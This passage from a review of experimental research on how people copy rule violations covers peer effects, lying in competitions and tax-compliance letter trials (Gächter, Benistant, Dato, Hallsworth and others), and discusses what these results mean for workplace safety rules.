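In the clean hospital garage, drivers who saw a stranger drop a handbill littered less than drivers who did not. In the on-screen experiment, by contrast, people who saw one violator among compliant peers were less likely to wait than those who saw only compliant peers, whatever the group's size.

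Some of the influence lasted into the third round, when participants were alone again. Each extra 10 points in the share of violators that a participant had seen raised that participant's own rate of breaking the rule by 1.2 points. A closer analysis suggests that the effect depended on whether participants had seen any violation at all. Those who had seen only waiting peers complied about 8 points more than the others, and the exact share of violators made no further difference. The effect may also extend to other rules, as *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers* (Goerg, Himmler and König, 2024) cites evidence that seeing a norm broken in one situation can affect behavior in a different one.

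Watching violators also changed beliefs about what others consider appropriate. Gächter and colleagues paid about 490 new participants to predict how others would rate each choice. About 10% of those who had seen nobody else thought that most people would call jumping the light socially appropriate, compared with 42% of those who had seen six violators. Yet at least 87% of the latter group still thought that waiting was appropriate. Seeing others break the rule made breaking it seem more excusable without making obedience seem foolish, as one would expect if violations spread by weakening guilt.

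### Harm to others and punishment

Most safety rules exist because breaking them can hurt someone. In another experiment, Gächter and colleagues promised a dollar to the Red Cross for each participant and canceled the donation if that participant jumped the light. Compliance rose from 55% to 61%. The researchers then added punishment, in which a violator lost all the money from the task. With a 10% chance of punishment, compliance was almost unchanged at 62%. A simple calculation would predict this, because jumping the light was still worth about 77 cents on average, compared with 35 for waiting. With a 90% chance, jumping was worth less than 9 cents, and compliance rose, but only to 78%.

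The share who said they would wait whatever others did also rose, from 26% in the basic version to 39% with the charity and 57% with both the charity and the 90% punishment. A model with fixed thresholds cannot easily explain this rise, because it assumes that people look only at what others do. A model in which each person weighs the gain from breaking the rule against a moral cost predicts it, because when the gain is smaller, fewer people need to see others comply in order to comply themselves. However, each group consisted of different people, so the experiment cannot show that any one person's threshold changed.

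Participants knew the exact chance of punishment, yet their stated answers still depended on how many others complied. This contradicts the view that people copy violators only because they learn about enforcement from them.

Dependence on others seems to have been weaker when the charity stood to lose. Stated answers from the same experiment gave a slope of 0.24 without the charity and about half that with it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The estimates of how strongly people respond to one another therefore vary a good deal with the method and the setting:

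| How Gächter and colleagues measured the response | Slope | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Stated answers, two end points | 0.34 | 1.5 |
| Stated answers, line fitted through all five | 0.39 | 1.6 |
| Stated answers, repeated in 2018 | 0.24 | 1.3 |
| The same, when a breach costs a charity a dollar | 0.13 | 1.1 |
| Watching peers on a screen | 0.19 | 1.2 |

The last row is the best guide to behavior because people reacted to what they saw, not to a hypothetical number. By that measure, peers would add about a quarter to the direct effect of a policy.

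### Does it matter who breaks the rule?

People may copy their own group and ignore outsiders, or even do the opposite of what outsiders do. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025) tested this with 7,033 Americans in *Group identity and peer effects in rule-following*. Participants moved a circle up a Y-shaped path. One branch paid a dollar and the other 50 cents, and the rule was to take the 50-cent branch. Before choosing, each person watched seven earlier participants take their turns. In some conditions all seven obeyed, and in the others one broke the rule.

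The researchers grouped people by whether they saw a striped dress in a photograph as blue and black or as white and gold. In a pilot study, people asked to split a dollar between two strangers favored the one who saw the dress as they did, about as strongly as Democrats and Republicans favored members of their own party.

After seeing seven peers follow the rule, 60.2% of participants followed it too, compared with 54.5% of those who saw one of the seven break it. One violator in seven raises the visible rate of rule breaking by about 14 percentage points, so compliance fell by around 0.4 points for each point of that increase, twice the average in the traffic-light task. The first violation seems to have a larger effect than later ones.

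The violator's group made no significant difference. Compliance fell by 8 points when one of seven insiders broke the rule and by 5.6 points when one of seven outsiders did. With about 700 people in each condition, the margin of error on the difference between the two effects is roughly ±7 points, so insiders could still be somewhat more influential. But an outsider's violation clearly did not make people more compliant.

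Seeing others break a rule did affect behavior in an older and much better-known experiment. Gino, Ayal and Ariely (2009), in *Contagion and Differentiation in Unethical Behavior*, gave each of 141 students at Carnegie Mellon University an envelope containing $10 and a sheet of 20 number puzzles. The students had five minutes, which was not enough to finish, and could keep 50 cents for each puzzle they solved. In some sessions they shredded their sheets before reporting their scores, so they could lie without being caught. Their reported scores were more than 50% higher than those of students whose answers the experimenter checked.

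In two further conditions, an actor stood up after about a minute, announced that he had solved everything, shredded his sheet and left with the full $10. He wore either a plain T-shirt, to pass for a fellow student, or a University of Pittsburgh T-shirt. Compared with students in the shredder sessions without an actor, those who watched the apparent fellow student reported higher scores, and those who watched the apparent outsider reported lower ones. Nine of the 37 students who saw the actor in the plain shirt also claimed a perfect score, but only one of the 28 who saw him in the Pittsburgh shirt did. The apparent outsider was not a rival, because his gain cost the students nothing.

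Gino and colleagues used this to argue against a purely economic view of cheating, since both versions of the actor showed equally clearly that a cheat would get away with it. In a second experiment with 92 students, an actor only asked during the instructions whether cheating was allowed, and the experimenter answered that participants could do whatever they wanted. Reported scores fell. The researchers concluded that the question had reminded people of their own standards, and that this reminder outweighed the apparent permission.

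An outsider's cheating made students more honest, while an outsider's breach in the Y-shaped task made people less obedient. One possible explanation among several is that the older result, from the student experiment, is unreliable. The researchers assigned conditions to whole sessions, and with twelve sessions and four conditions, each version of the actor appeared in only a few sessions. Students in the same room may also have influenced one another. Nobody can now reanalyze the data. Ariely and Ayal both state that they never had the raw data and that none is available to reproduce the results, according to the page for *Paper #135* on Many Co-Authors, a site where Gino's co-authors record the sources of data for their joint work.

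Another possibility is that the two experiments test reactions to different kinds of rule-breaking. Most people consider lying for money wrong, and they can feel better about their own group by disowning an outsider who lies. Taking the wrong branch of a Y harms nobody, so people have little reason to distance themselves from whoever does it. Bicchieri and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves. Ayal's note on the Many Co-Authors page cites a 2022 study by Vives, Cikara and FeldmanHall in which people behaved more morally after seeing an outsider behave immorally, which would support it. However, the note defends a paper Ayal co-wrote, so Ayal is not a neutral judge of which later studies match that paper.

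The groups also differed, since a neighboring university is part of a student's daily life, unlike the color of a dress. But the pilot study suggests that the weakness of the dress groups is not the whole explanation. Bicchieri and colleagues offer another possible reason, based on their earlier experiment on giving to and taking from a charity. In that experiment, good examples influenced people only when they came from someone close, while bad examples had an effect whoever set them. If the same pattern held in the Y-shaped task, closeness would have had little effect there, because the researchers varied only the bad example.

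The evidence so far suggests that seeing an outsider break a rule can lead others to break it too. Whether an outsider has less influence than an insider probably depends on how much moral weight the rule carries.

### Small breaches and unclear rules

Safety violations vary in severity. A driver can unbuckle for a whole shift or for the last ten yards, and a laboratory can skip a test or run a shortened one. *Contagion and escalation of rule violations*, a recent preprint, reports an experiment in which 750 people saw either major or minor violations. Seeing major violations strongly increased rule breaking, especially when the violators were socially close to the participant. After seeing minor violations, many participants committed minor ones themselves, and a minority committed worse ones. In a simulated population based on these responses, even a small number of people who escalated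 could turn widespread compliance into general rule breaking. Compliance might therefore collapse even where people's average response to others' violations is modest, though this happened only in the simulation.

Small breaches may be persuasive because they are easy to excuse. In *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023) used the traffic-light task with 1,620 Americans, some of whom saw a yellow light for three seconds before the green. The rule was still to wait for green, which came after 12 seconds either way. Without a yellow light or peers, 58% waited, compared with 39% when the yellow light was added.

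Molleman and colleagues also showed some people a single peer. When the rule was clear, compliance fell to 47% if the peer went through at once, and to 39% if the peer waited nine seconds and then went three seconds early. A peer who bent the rule therefore reduced compliance at least as much as one who ignored it. A peer who waited for green raised compliance only to 64%, which again suggests that good examples affect people less than bad ones.

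Compliance was no lower with both the yellow light and the rule-bending peer than with either alone. Molleman and colleagues take this to mean that many people comply until they find an excuse not to, and that a single excuse is enough. If they are right, bad examples should reduce compliance most when rules are clear. When a rule is vague, such as a requirement to test a product "adequately", the people who would have followed a bad example may already have found their own way around it.

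### From a traffic light to a safety rule

Random assignment lets these experiments isolate influence better than most workplace studies could, but they use a rule with no purpose and a reward of 50 cents.

Experiments with a pointless rule leave out much of what workers can learn from a colleague's violation. A forklift driver who sees others go unbelted for a year without an accident concludes, rightly or wrongly, that the belt matters less than the safety officer claims. A participant who sees a circle run a red light learns nothing about safety, because waiting never protected anybody. In this respect, the experiments probably understate how far violations of a real safety rule would spread.

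Harm to others may have the opposite effect. When a charity's dollar was at stake, more people obeyed regardless of what others did, and a person whose shortcut could injure a colleague has a much stronger reason to obey. But the harm in the experiment was certain and immediate, while most skipped safety checks hurt nobody. The charity treatment therefore better represents removing the guard from a machine someone else is about to use than skipping one test out of fifty.

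None of the experiments that showed peers on the screen varied the size of the reward, so they cannot show whether bad examples have more influence when there is more to gain. A fall of about six percentage points from 60% also does not carry over to a rule that 99% of staff follow. The people who still break such a rule, or are close to breaking it, may be very different from the conditional rule-followers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

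The participants also could not frown at one another or report a breach, as colleagues can. At work, a manager who sees a breach and does nothing signals to the whole shift that the rule need not be taken seriously. The experimenter's silence meant little, because participants knew from the start that nobody would enforce the rule.

Finally, the participants saw every move their peers made, but only once. At work many breaches stay hidden, which should slow their spread, but the same people see the visible ones again and again. Gächter and colleagues note that in related experiments on contributions to a common fund, watching others can gradually reduce cooperation, and they call for research on how rule-following changes when people observe one another repeatedly.

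## Laboratory experiments on rivals who can cheat

The participants in the traffic-light task were peers, but rivals for a prize may cheat even if they have no wish to copy anyone. The prize can make a lie worth more than it would be under ordinary pay, and people may want to win for its own sake. They may also suspect that the rival will cheat, leaving an honest player with nothing. Only this suspicion depends on beliefs about the rival, so an experimenter who wants to study it has to vary whether the rival can cheat.

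### Dice in Lyon

Benistant, Galeotti and Villeval (2022), in *Competition, information, and the erosion of morals*, used a dice experiment to study rivals who could cheat. Their earlier working paper, *The Distinct Impact of Information and Incentives on Cheating* (2021), gives the full design and results. They recruited 356 people in Lyon, about nine in ten of them students, and kept them in the same pairs for the whole session. Participants rolled a die in a sealed cup 24 times and reported the color each time. The three colors were equally likely, with red earning two points, yellow one and blue none. Nobody else could see the die, so no single lie could be proved, but an honest participant would average one point per roll.

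Some participants earned a piece rate of 18 euro cents per point, whatever their partner reported. Others played a tournament in which the partner with more points earned 36 cents per point and the other earned nothing. In a variant of the tournament, only one partner had a real die. The computer rolled and recorded the result for the other, and both partners knew this. Under each arrangement, some participants saw their partner's reports after every roll and the rest saw them only at the end.

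| Average points reported per roll (honest average: 1.00) | Partner's reports shown at the end | Partner's reports shown after every roll |
|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 1.22 | 1.34 |
| Tournament, rival cannot cheat | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Tournament, both can cheat | 1.55 | 1.51 |

People lied under every arrangement, though most lied less than they could have. Lying was most common in the tournament where both rivals could cheat. When reports stayed hidden until the end of that tournament, 27% of participants claimed red on all 24 rolls, compared with 5% under the piece rate.

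Benistant and colleagues conclude that competition increases lying only if both players can cheat. The evidence that the rival's ability to cheat matters is fairly strong. Participants reported significantly more points when both could cheat than when only one could, although a regression with controls confirmed this only when they reported at the end. The evidence that competition makes no difference when the rival cannot cheat is weaker. When participants reported at the end, the average was 1.32 in the tournament with such a rival and 1.22 under the piece rate. The gap narrowly missed significance, so competition itself may well have a small effect.

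Under the piece rate, the partner is a peer and not a rival, and seeing the partner's reports after every roll raised the average from 1.22 to 1.34. This peer effect was significant in a direct comparison, but in the regression only the fall in blue reports came close to significance, so the evidence for it is not very secure. Seeing a rival's reports did not raise the average.

Participants in the tournament still responded to their rivals. Partners who saw each other's reports ended with much more similar totals than partners who did not, under both the tournament and the piece rate. In the tournament, seeing running reports also cut the share of participants who claimed red every time from 27% to 10%. A player who can see the rival's total needs to lie only enough to stay ahead, which may be why more information did not increase lying on average.

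Benistant and colleagues prefer an explanation based on expectations, and tested it on 102 new participants. Before each roll, these participants guessed what 24 people from earlier sessions had reported, and could earn money for accurate guesses. At the start, their guesses of the average report were 13% too low under the piece rate but only 3% too low in the tournament. Piece-rate participants shown running reports would therefore have learned that others lied more than they had thought, while tournament participants would have learned very little. This fits the model by Le Maux and colleagues, in which information about lying matters only when it corrects a mistaken belief.

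The follow-up is weaker support than it first appears, because the difference between the two groups' errors was borderline significant and the tournament no longer produced significantly more lying than the piece rate (1.55 points per roll against 1.46). Benistant and colleagues suspect that asking participants about other people before every roll made them compare themselves with others, even when they were not competing.

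### How a rival's lies change the money

In the Lyon tournament, a rival who can cheat also changes how much a lie helps. Honest totals usually fall between 20 and 28 points, and against an honest rival, four false points are enough to win about three times in four. But when both players could cheat, the average total was about 37. Against a rival who claims 37, an honest player would win roughly once in a thousand times, and four false points would hardly help. Someone who suspects such a rival must either lie a great deal or give up on the prize. The extra lying could therefore come from a feeling that the contest is unfair, or just from working out what it takes to win.

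The money at stake cannot be the whole explanation, however. By a rough calculation, the first false point was worth about 80 cents on average in the tournament against a rival who could not cheat, and 18 cents under the piece rate. Yet participants lied only slightly more in that tournament, if at all. Benistant and colleagues cite an experiment by Kajackaite and Gneezy in which multiplying the reward for a lie by 50 did not increase lying, as long as people feared exposure. Other experiments have found more lying or sabotage when the gap between the winner's and the loser's prize is larger, so the effect of money is not settled.

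An earlier contest from the same laboratory had quite different results. Benistant and Villeval (2019), in *Unethical Behavior and Group Identity in Contests*, had participants compete over 16 rounds, with a new opponent each time. In each round they had 30 seconds to convert letters into numbers using a table. The computer then gave each player a random number between −5 and 5 to add to their score. In half the rounds players reported their own number and could cheat by raising it, and in the other half they reported their opponent's and could cheat by lowering it. The winner got 100 units of experimental money and the loser 50.

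About 54% of participants misreported at least once, and those who lied usually did so to the full extent. They cut their rival's number as often, and by as much, as they inflated their own. Their beliefs about other people's misreporting had no effect on their own. Benistant and Villeval also grouped participants by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, but the rival's group had no effect on misreporting either. Participants expected other people to treat the two groups differently but did not do so themselves. Benistant and Villeval attribute the lying to an "unconditional desire to win".

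Liars should have expected more lying simply by assuming that others behave as they do, so it is surprising that lying was not linked to beliefs about others' lying. Beliefs and groups also made no difference when Benistant and Villeval ran a version in which the experimenters couldn't tell who lied. This weakens one possible explanation, that because the experimenters could see the true numbers in the original version, the people who lied anyway may have been those who cared least about what others did or thought. The only change in the second version was that players inflated their own number by more than they cut their rival's.

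The prize rule is a better explanation. A player's chance of winning was their own final score divided by the sum of both scores. Suppose both players convert 15 letters and draw a zero. Claiming a 5 raises a player's chance from 50% to 57% if the rival is honest (20 out of 35), and from 43% to 50% if the rival also claims a 5 (20 out of 40). The lie adds seven percentage points either way, so, as in the two-athlete doping game, someone who cares only about money has no reason to respond to a rival's cheating. In the Lyon dice tournament, by contrast, the higher total won the whole prize, so the more a rival lied, the more a player had to lie to win. Participants there also faced the same rival for 24 rolls, while players in the earlier contest met a new opponent each round and never learned whether that opponent had lied.

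### The wish to win

Neither experiment can show whether people like winning for its own sake, because competition also changed participants' pay. Dato, Feess and Nieken (2024), in *Lying in competitive environments*, kept the pay the same. Their participants, recruited online in Britain and the United States, rolled a die in private and were asked to report LOW for one to four or HIGH for five or six. The prize was £1.20 and the consolation prize was 20 pence.

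In the contest, a player who reported HIGH against an opponent's LOW won the larger prize, and a random draw settled ties. Reporting HIGH therefore always raised the chance of winning by 50 percentage points, from 50% to 100% against a LOW report and from 0% to 50% against a HIGH one. Dato and colleagues then replaced the competitor with a random draw that simulated the reports of earlier contestants, and a passive bystander received the other prize. A lie still brought the same gain and did the same harm to someone else. A final group had neither a competitor nor a bystander.

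The model behind the design is short. People lie if their guilt about lying is below

(1 − φ)(Δ + w)/2,

where Δ is what the larger prize is worth to them over the smaller one, w is the extra pleasure of beating someone, and φ is how much they care about the other person compared with themselves. The division by two is there because a lie changes the chance of winning by one half. With a bystander, w is zero, and for someone playing alone φ is zero as well. Suppose Δ is 1, w is 0.4 and φ is 0.2. Participants then lie if their guilt is below 0.56 in the contest, 0.50 when alone and 0.40 with a bystander. The rival's honesty does not appear in the formula.

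The results came out in the same order. In the contest, 57.4% reported HIGH, compared with 53.9% of those playing alone and 49.6% of those with a bystander. An honest group would report HIGH a third of the time. If nobody understated their roll, about 36% of those who rolled low lied in the contest, 31% when playing alone and 24% with a bystander. The difference between the contest and bystander conditions was significant, and Dato and colleagues attribute it to wanting to win. The other differences were not significant. When a contest is compared with individual pay, the pleasure of winning and the reluctance to hurt a competitor roughly cancel out.

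One objection is that people may have lied because they felt freer to deceive a competitor who might be lying too, rather than because they wanted to win. Dato and colleagues asked a separate group to rate how socially acceptable a lie was in each of the three versions, and the group found lying about equally unacceptable in all of them. This weakens the objection somewhat, although people may not apply their general views of lying to their own case.

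### Suspicion when the money stays the same

Dato and colleagues also ran a version of the bystander experiment in which participants could suspect another person of lying. They replaced the random draw with the report of a real person from an earlier contest, who could have lied and would gain nothing from the result. In this version, 52.6% of participants reported HIGH, which was not significantly different from the 49.6% who did so against a random draw, but was significantly below the share in new contest sessions run at about the same time.

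In an earlier experiment by Dato and others, two people reported in turn, and the first could lie in some contests but not in others. The financial gain from lying was the same in every contest. The second reporter did not lie significantly more when the first could lie. Together with the contest between letter converters, this result suggests that a rival's cheating matters mainly when it changes what an honest player stands to win.

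*A comparison of individual and group behavior in a competition* (Dannenberg and Khachatryan, 2020) reports a result that fits this less well. The experiment varied whether competitors could cheat in a contest where this did alter the incentives, because rivals who could not lie reported lower results. According to Dato and colleagues, the competitor's ability to cheat made no significant difference to lying. But groups competing with other groups cheated much more than individuals competing with individuals, and Dannenberg and Khachatryan found that groups "react strongly to the other group's ability to cheat". They attribute most of the gap to what each expected of the competitor. If so, suspicion may matter more to teams than to people who decide alone, which would be important for companies.

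Dato and colleagues also discuss a laboratory market in which participants played firms. In some sessions the computer set each firm's costs, and in others participants rolled a die in private and reported the costs themselves, so they could profit by claiming low ones. Some were monopolists, while others competed on price with one rival whose reported costs they could see. Monopolists had the most to gain from lying, but participants with a rival tended to lie more, though not always significantly so. The chance to lie also intensified competition, as rivals charged lower prices when lying was possible, and lower reported costs did not explain all of the difference.

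Lying and competition reinforced each other in that market. A firm that thinks its rival has room to cut corners may lower its price, and the lower price then gives both firms more reason to cut corners. This mechanism differs from copying because neither firm needs to see the other break a rule.

### Forty-five designs for one question

Each of these experiments tests one kind of contest, and small design choices, such as how a prize is divided, seem to change the result. *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) measured how much such choices matter. The organizers invited research teams to design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behavior, comparing a competitive condition with a non-competitive one. Ninety-five teams submitted designs. The organizers picked 50 at random, and 45 of those teams delivered working software. The organizers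 then randomly assigned 18,123 people to the 45 experiments, about 400 to each.

The designs tested the same question in very different ways. In one, participants solved number puzzles for 10 pence per claimed solution, and those in the competitive condition earned another 70 pence if they claimed more than a randomly chosen opponent. In another, groups of 25 competed for £10 by positioning sliders on a screen, and the researchers then measured how much of 50 pence each person gave to charity. Twenty-three designs measured cheating or deception, and most of the others measured generosity.

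On average, competition made behavior slightly worse, by 0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). If half of a group would lie without competition, an effect of that size would raise the share who lie by about four percentage points. Dato and colleagues attribute a difference nearly twice as large, about 0.16 standard deviations, to the wish to win.

The effect varied widely between designs. After allowing for chance, Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.17, twice the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would make people behave better in about three designs in ten. Of the 45 experiments, seven found a harmful effect at the 5% level and two found a beneficial one. Three features of the designs together explained only about 6% of the variation: whether they measured cheating or generosity,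 whether winning paid money, and whether bad behavior helped a participant win. Other teams had rated the designs, and the lower-rated half showed a clear effect while the higher-rated half did not, but ratings and effects were not systematically related across all 45.

The project could not test the effect of suspecting a rival of cheating, because each team compared competition with no competition, not one kind of rival with another. It is still a good reason for caution about the Lyon dice experiment, because a single well-run experiment on competition is a poor guide to how a differently designed one would turn out, and the one-sided tournament is a single design from one city.

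### Careers, companies and outsiders

A session in Lyon lasted about 45 minutes and paid an average of €13, including €5 for turning up. Participants could not lose a job and did not have to work beside their rival the following week. Dato and colleagues think their own experiment understates the wish to win for similar reasons, because people care more about winning through skill than through luck and feel more strongly about rivals they know. On the other hand, an employee's dishonesty can be discovered years later, unlike a lie about a single hidden die roll.

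Workers also choose their careers, whereas experimenters assign people to a contest. In an experiment by Faravelli, Friesen and Gangadharan that Dato and colleagues review, people cheated more in a contest than under a piece rate, but the difference disappeared when they could choose their own pay scheme. Benistant and Villeval take the experiment as a sign that less honest people may prefer competitive pay. Such sorting could lead to more cheating in industries with large prizes even if competition doesn't change anyone's behavior.

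Participants in the one-sided tournament knew that their rival was honest, because the computer reported the rival's rolls. Companies can rarely be so sure about each other. If the Lyon result carries over, a trustworthy outside check on one firm would make its competitors more honest, including those that nobody checks. This benefit of inspection would be separate from the fear of getting caught, and it would depend on managers believing the inspector and on their staff seeing the same evidence about rivals as they do.

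Most safety rules protect people outside the contest, such as customers, neighbors or patients. In these experiments, the person who lost money from cheating was nearly always the rival, who could often cheat too, or the experimenter. The closest to an outsider was the bystander in the experiment by Dato and colleagues, but this person could lose only a pound. HIGH reports were 49.6% with a bystander and 53.9% without one, a difference that was not significant. None of the dice games, contests or markets described here let participants beat a rival by putting a third person in danger.

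## Field experiments on taxpayers

Tax authorities write to millions of people every year and can change a sentence in a letter at almost no cost. Researchers have used this to study real obligations worth hundreds or thousands of pounds instead of games worth 50 cents. In the standard experiment, an authority takes a list of taxpayers, such as everyone who missed a deadline, and randomly sends each one either a plain reminder or the same reminder with an added sentence about how many people pay. The authority's records show who paid. Sorting, shared circumstances and the reflection problem cannot explain a difference between the two groups, because the letters are assigned at random.

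The comparison group needs a reminder too, because almost any message prompts people to act. In *Nudging tax compliance* (Di Bartolomeo, Fedeli and Papa, 2026), 192 laboratory participants declared income for tax over 32 rounds. In some rounds, half of them received a message that contained no new information about audits, and everyone knew that the chance of an audit was 50% with or without it. The message still cut the probability of evasion by about 16 percentage points. An authority that compared a letter about other taxpayers with no letter could therefore mistake the effect of receiving a reminder for the effect of learning about other taxpayers.

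### Telling late payers that most people pay

The best-known experiments of this kind are two UK trials covering more than 200,000 people, which Hallsworth, List and colleagues ran with the tax authority, HMRC, and reported in *The Behavioralist As Tax Collector* (2017). The first, in August 2011, involved 101,471 people who had declared their income but missed the July 31 payment deadline. Each owed between £400 and £100,000.

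Of those who got the plain reminder, 35.8% paid at least something within 23 days, before the next reminder could reach them. Adding "Nine out of ten people pay their tax on time" raised this by 1.3 percentage points, and a version that specified people in the UK raised it by 2.1. The most effective letter also told recipients that they were "in the very small minority of people who have not paid us yet", and raised payment by 3.8 points. Two other letters described only what taxes do for hospitals, roads and schools, without mentioning other taxpayers, and each raised payment by 1.6 points.

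Hallsworth and colleagues often quote an effect of 5.1 points for the most effective letter, after adjusting for age, sex and size of debt. Such adjustments should make little difference when letters are assigned at random, and they barely changed the other estimates. The unadjusted estimate of 3.8 points is safer, and the researchers use it to calculate the revenue.

The letter mostly brought forward payments that people would have made anyway. After 70 days, 80% of the comparison group had paid, and the advantage of the most effective letter had shrunk to one percentage point. By then HMRC had also sent more letters to everyone who still owed money and had begun to telephone them. The researchers estimate that the added sentences brought in £4.9 million earlier.

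### What others do and what others approve of

HMRC repeated the experiment a year later with 119,527 late payers and thirteen additions to the letter. In the plain-reminder group, 33.6% paid within 23 days. Each effect below has a margin of error of about ±1.6 percentage points.

| What HMRC added to the letter | Rise in payment (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| *What others do* | |
| Most people in the UK pay on time | 1.4 |
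| Most people in your area pay on time | 2.2 |
| Most people with a similar debt have already paid | 3.0 |
| Both of the previous two | 5.0 |
| You are in the small minority who have not paid | 4.7 |
| Nine in ten pay on time, and you are in the minority | 4.2 |
| *What people should do* | |
| Everyone should pay on time | 2.2 |
| Most people agree that everyone should | 0.6 |
| Nine in ten people agree | 1.7 |
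| 88% of people agree | 3.4 |
| *Other* | |
| Nine in ten agree, and nine in ten pay | 3.6 |
| We are charging you interest | 3.9 |
| How to pay, and whom to call | 3.2 |

Hallsworth and colleagues conclude that statements of what others do work better than statements of what others approve of, by 1.44 points on average. That is the difference between the average of the first six rows (3.4) and the average of the next four (2.0). But three of the first six either told recipients that they were in a minority or combined two statements. The other three, which only said what others do, averaged 2.2 points, hardly more than the statements of what others approve of. The two statements closest in wording are the first row and "most people agree that everyone should", and the 0.8-point difference between them is within the margin of error.

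Small changes in presentation mattered as much as the type of norm. The same survey result had twice the effect when written as "88%" rather than "nine out of ten". Hallsworth and colleagues suggest that the exact figure may have seemed more credible. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a pointed message about other taxpayers speeds up payment, but only weak evidence that descriptive beliefs matter more than normative ones.

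A sentence about interest charges worked about as well as most of the sentences about other people, so the norm letters may also have worked as threats. A person who learns that nearly everyone else has paid may conclude that the tax authority has few people left to chase. Hallsworth and colleagues tested this by showing some of the letters to 231 people in Chicago. On a scale from 0 to 10 for how threatening it felt, the letter saying that nine in ten people pay scored 1.7, and the version that added that the recipient was in the minority scored 5.2. The readers did not think the second letter made detection or punishment significantly more likely, so the researchers call this weak evidence that the letters worked as threats. The participants were also Americans imagining a debt rather than British people who had one.

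The letters worked best on people who normally pay on time. Among recipients who had not been late in the previous two years, combining the nine-in-ten sentence with the minority sentence raised payment by 7.4 percentage points. Among those who had been late, it raised payment by 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant. These results give managers little reason to expect that telling habitual rule breakers how well everyone else behaves will improve their compliance.

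### Minnesota

Twenty years earlier, Minnesota's revenue department had tested a similar idea. In 1994, it sent two letters with different moral appeals to two large groups of taxpayers and no letter to a third group. In *Do Normative Appeals Affect Tax Compliance?*, Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (2001) compared how much each group's reported income and tax payments changed between 1993 and 1994. They found little evidence of an overall effect, although some subgroups of taxpayers did seem to respond.

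This null result is stronger than it looks because the comparison group received nothing, so even the reminder of duty that any message might give should have produced a difference. But the outcome was also harder to change, because the Minnesotans had to decide how much to declare, while HMRC's late payers had already declared what they owed and only had to send the money.

Coleman (2007), in *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment*, reports a more favorable result from experiments that the same department ran in 1995 and 1996. Coleman argues that taxpayers who overestimate the rate of evasion comply more once they learn the true rate. The model of lying by Le Maux and colleagues would predict this. Hallsworth and colleagues describe a similar pattern in an Austrian experiment on television license fees. Information about other people's compliance had no significant effect overall,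 but there were signs that it helped in areas where evasion was high and people had more reason to think it was normal.

### Putting the trials together

*Nudging for Tax Compliance* (2020) pooled about a thousand estimates from 45 randomized trials and found that appeals to taxpayers' morals, which include norm letters, were ineffective on average compared with a neutral letter. Threats of audits and penalties raised the probability of compliance by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points more than other messages did.

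In a much revised version under the same title, Antinyan and Asatryan (2024) cover up to 73 trials and find that moral appeals do have a small effect. The calculation has to deal with the fact that some trials compare letters with silence and others with a reminder. Antinyan and Asatryan treat each measured effect as a sum:

effect = r (if the comparison group got no letter) + n (for a moral or other non-threatening message) or d (for a threat).

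In the average experiment, about 25% of people comply without any letter. A plain reminder raises this by an estimated 2.7 points, to 27.7%. Adding a moral appeal to the reminder raises compliance by another 1.4 points, to 29.1%, while adding a threat instead raises it by 3.2 points, to 30.9%. A moral appeal should therefore appear to add 4.1 points in a trial that compares it with no letter, but only 1.4 in a trial like HMRC's, which compares it with a plain reminder.

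The revised version includes more trials, and its main results now rest on 270 estimates from 53 papers, all measuring whether a taxpayer complied at all. Antinyan and Asatryan chose these as each paper's main estimates, leaving out results for subgroups, for example. When they include the omitted estimates, the effect of moral appeals falls to 1.0 point and just misses statistical significance. The effect is small in both versions, but it was not statistically significant in the earlier one and is barely significant in the main results of the revision. The gap between threats and moral appeals is much the same in both.

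Even 1.4 points may be too high. Antinyan and Asatryan found that the less precise estimates lean toward positive effects, as would happen if researchers left disappointing results unreported. They also found that more than 60% of the results near a threshold of statistical significance fall on the significant side, when about half should. They cite researchers who found that trials run by government "nudge units" had an average effect one-sixth as large as that of trials published by academics, and who attributed the difference largely to selective publication.

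Norm letters did not do significantly better than other moral appeals. Within the same study, a letter about what most people do raised compliance by 2.3 points less than a threat, compared with 2.9 points less for letters about public services and 2.8 for general appeals to duty. The latter two did not differ significantly from each other either. All kinds of letter worked better, by about 2.7 points, on people who had already missed a deadline, which is one reason HMRC's results look better than the average.

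Other reviews rank the messages the same way. J-PAL's *Improving tax compliance through reminder messages for taxpayers*, a 2022 review by a research center that specializes in randomized trials, lists 17 countries where threats worked better than other messages. In Rwanda, however, friendly letters generally did better. In Australia, Guatemala and Peru, a threat combined with a message about norms or fairness worked better than a threat alone. In a later experiment on tax messages, Floyd, Hallsworth and colleagues also found that descriptions of the tax collector's monitoring and enforcement were the main drivers of compliance.

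Audit warnings can also backfire. In *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998) found that a warning in Minnesota worked much better on people with more opportunity to evade, but that high earners who received it reported sharply less income than those who did not. The researchers suggest that wealthy taxpayers treat an audit as a negotiation, in which case a low declaration would be their opening offer.

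The advantage of threats does not prove that fear matters more than other people's conduct. In a summary for policymakers, Antinyan and Asatryan point out that moral motives may be important but too deep-rooted for a letter from the tax office to change much. Recipients may also find the tax office easier to believe about audits, since it carries them out. The effect measured in a trial depends on both how far the letter shifts a belief and how much that belief matters, and few trials measured beliefs. With the slope of 0.19 from the on-screen traffic-light experiment, a norm letter that raised recipients' estimate of the share of people who pay by 20 points would raise compliance by 3.8 points. If the letter raised their estimate by only 7 points, compliance would rise by 1.3 points, close to the average in the trials, even though the peer effect was the same.

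### When good news backfires

J-PAL reports that messages telling people that others pay their taxes lowered compliance in Belgium and in a London borough, compared with the standard bill or request for payment. The London message told residents that over 95% of their neighbors pay council tax, a local tax on households.

Mistaken beliefs may explain this as well. A household that has always paid its council tax may never have considered not paying. If it reads that 95% of residents pay, it learns that one in twenty does not, and Le Maux and colleagues' model predicts that such news would make it less honest. But HMRC's message went only to people who were already late, and they may have thought that plenty of others were late too. Nobody appears to have asked the Londoners what they believed before the bill arrived, so this explanation remains a guess.

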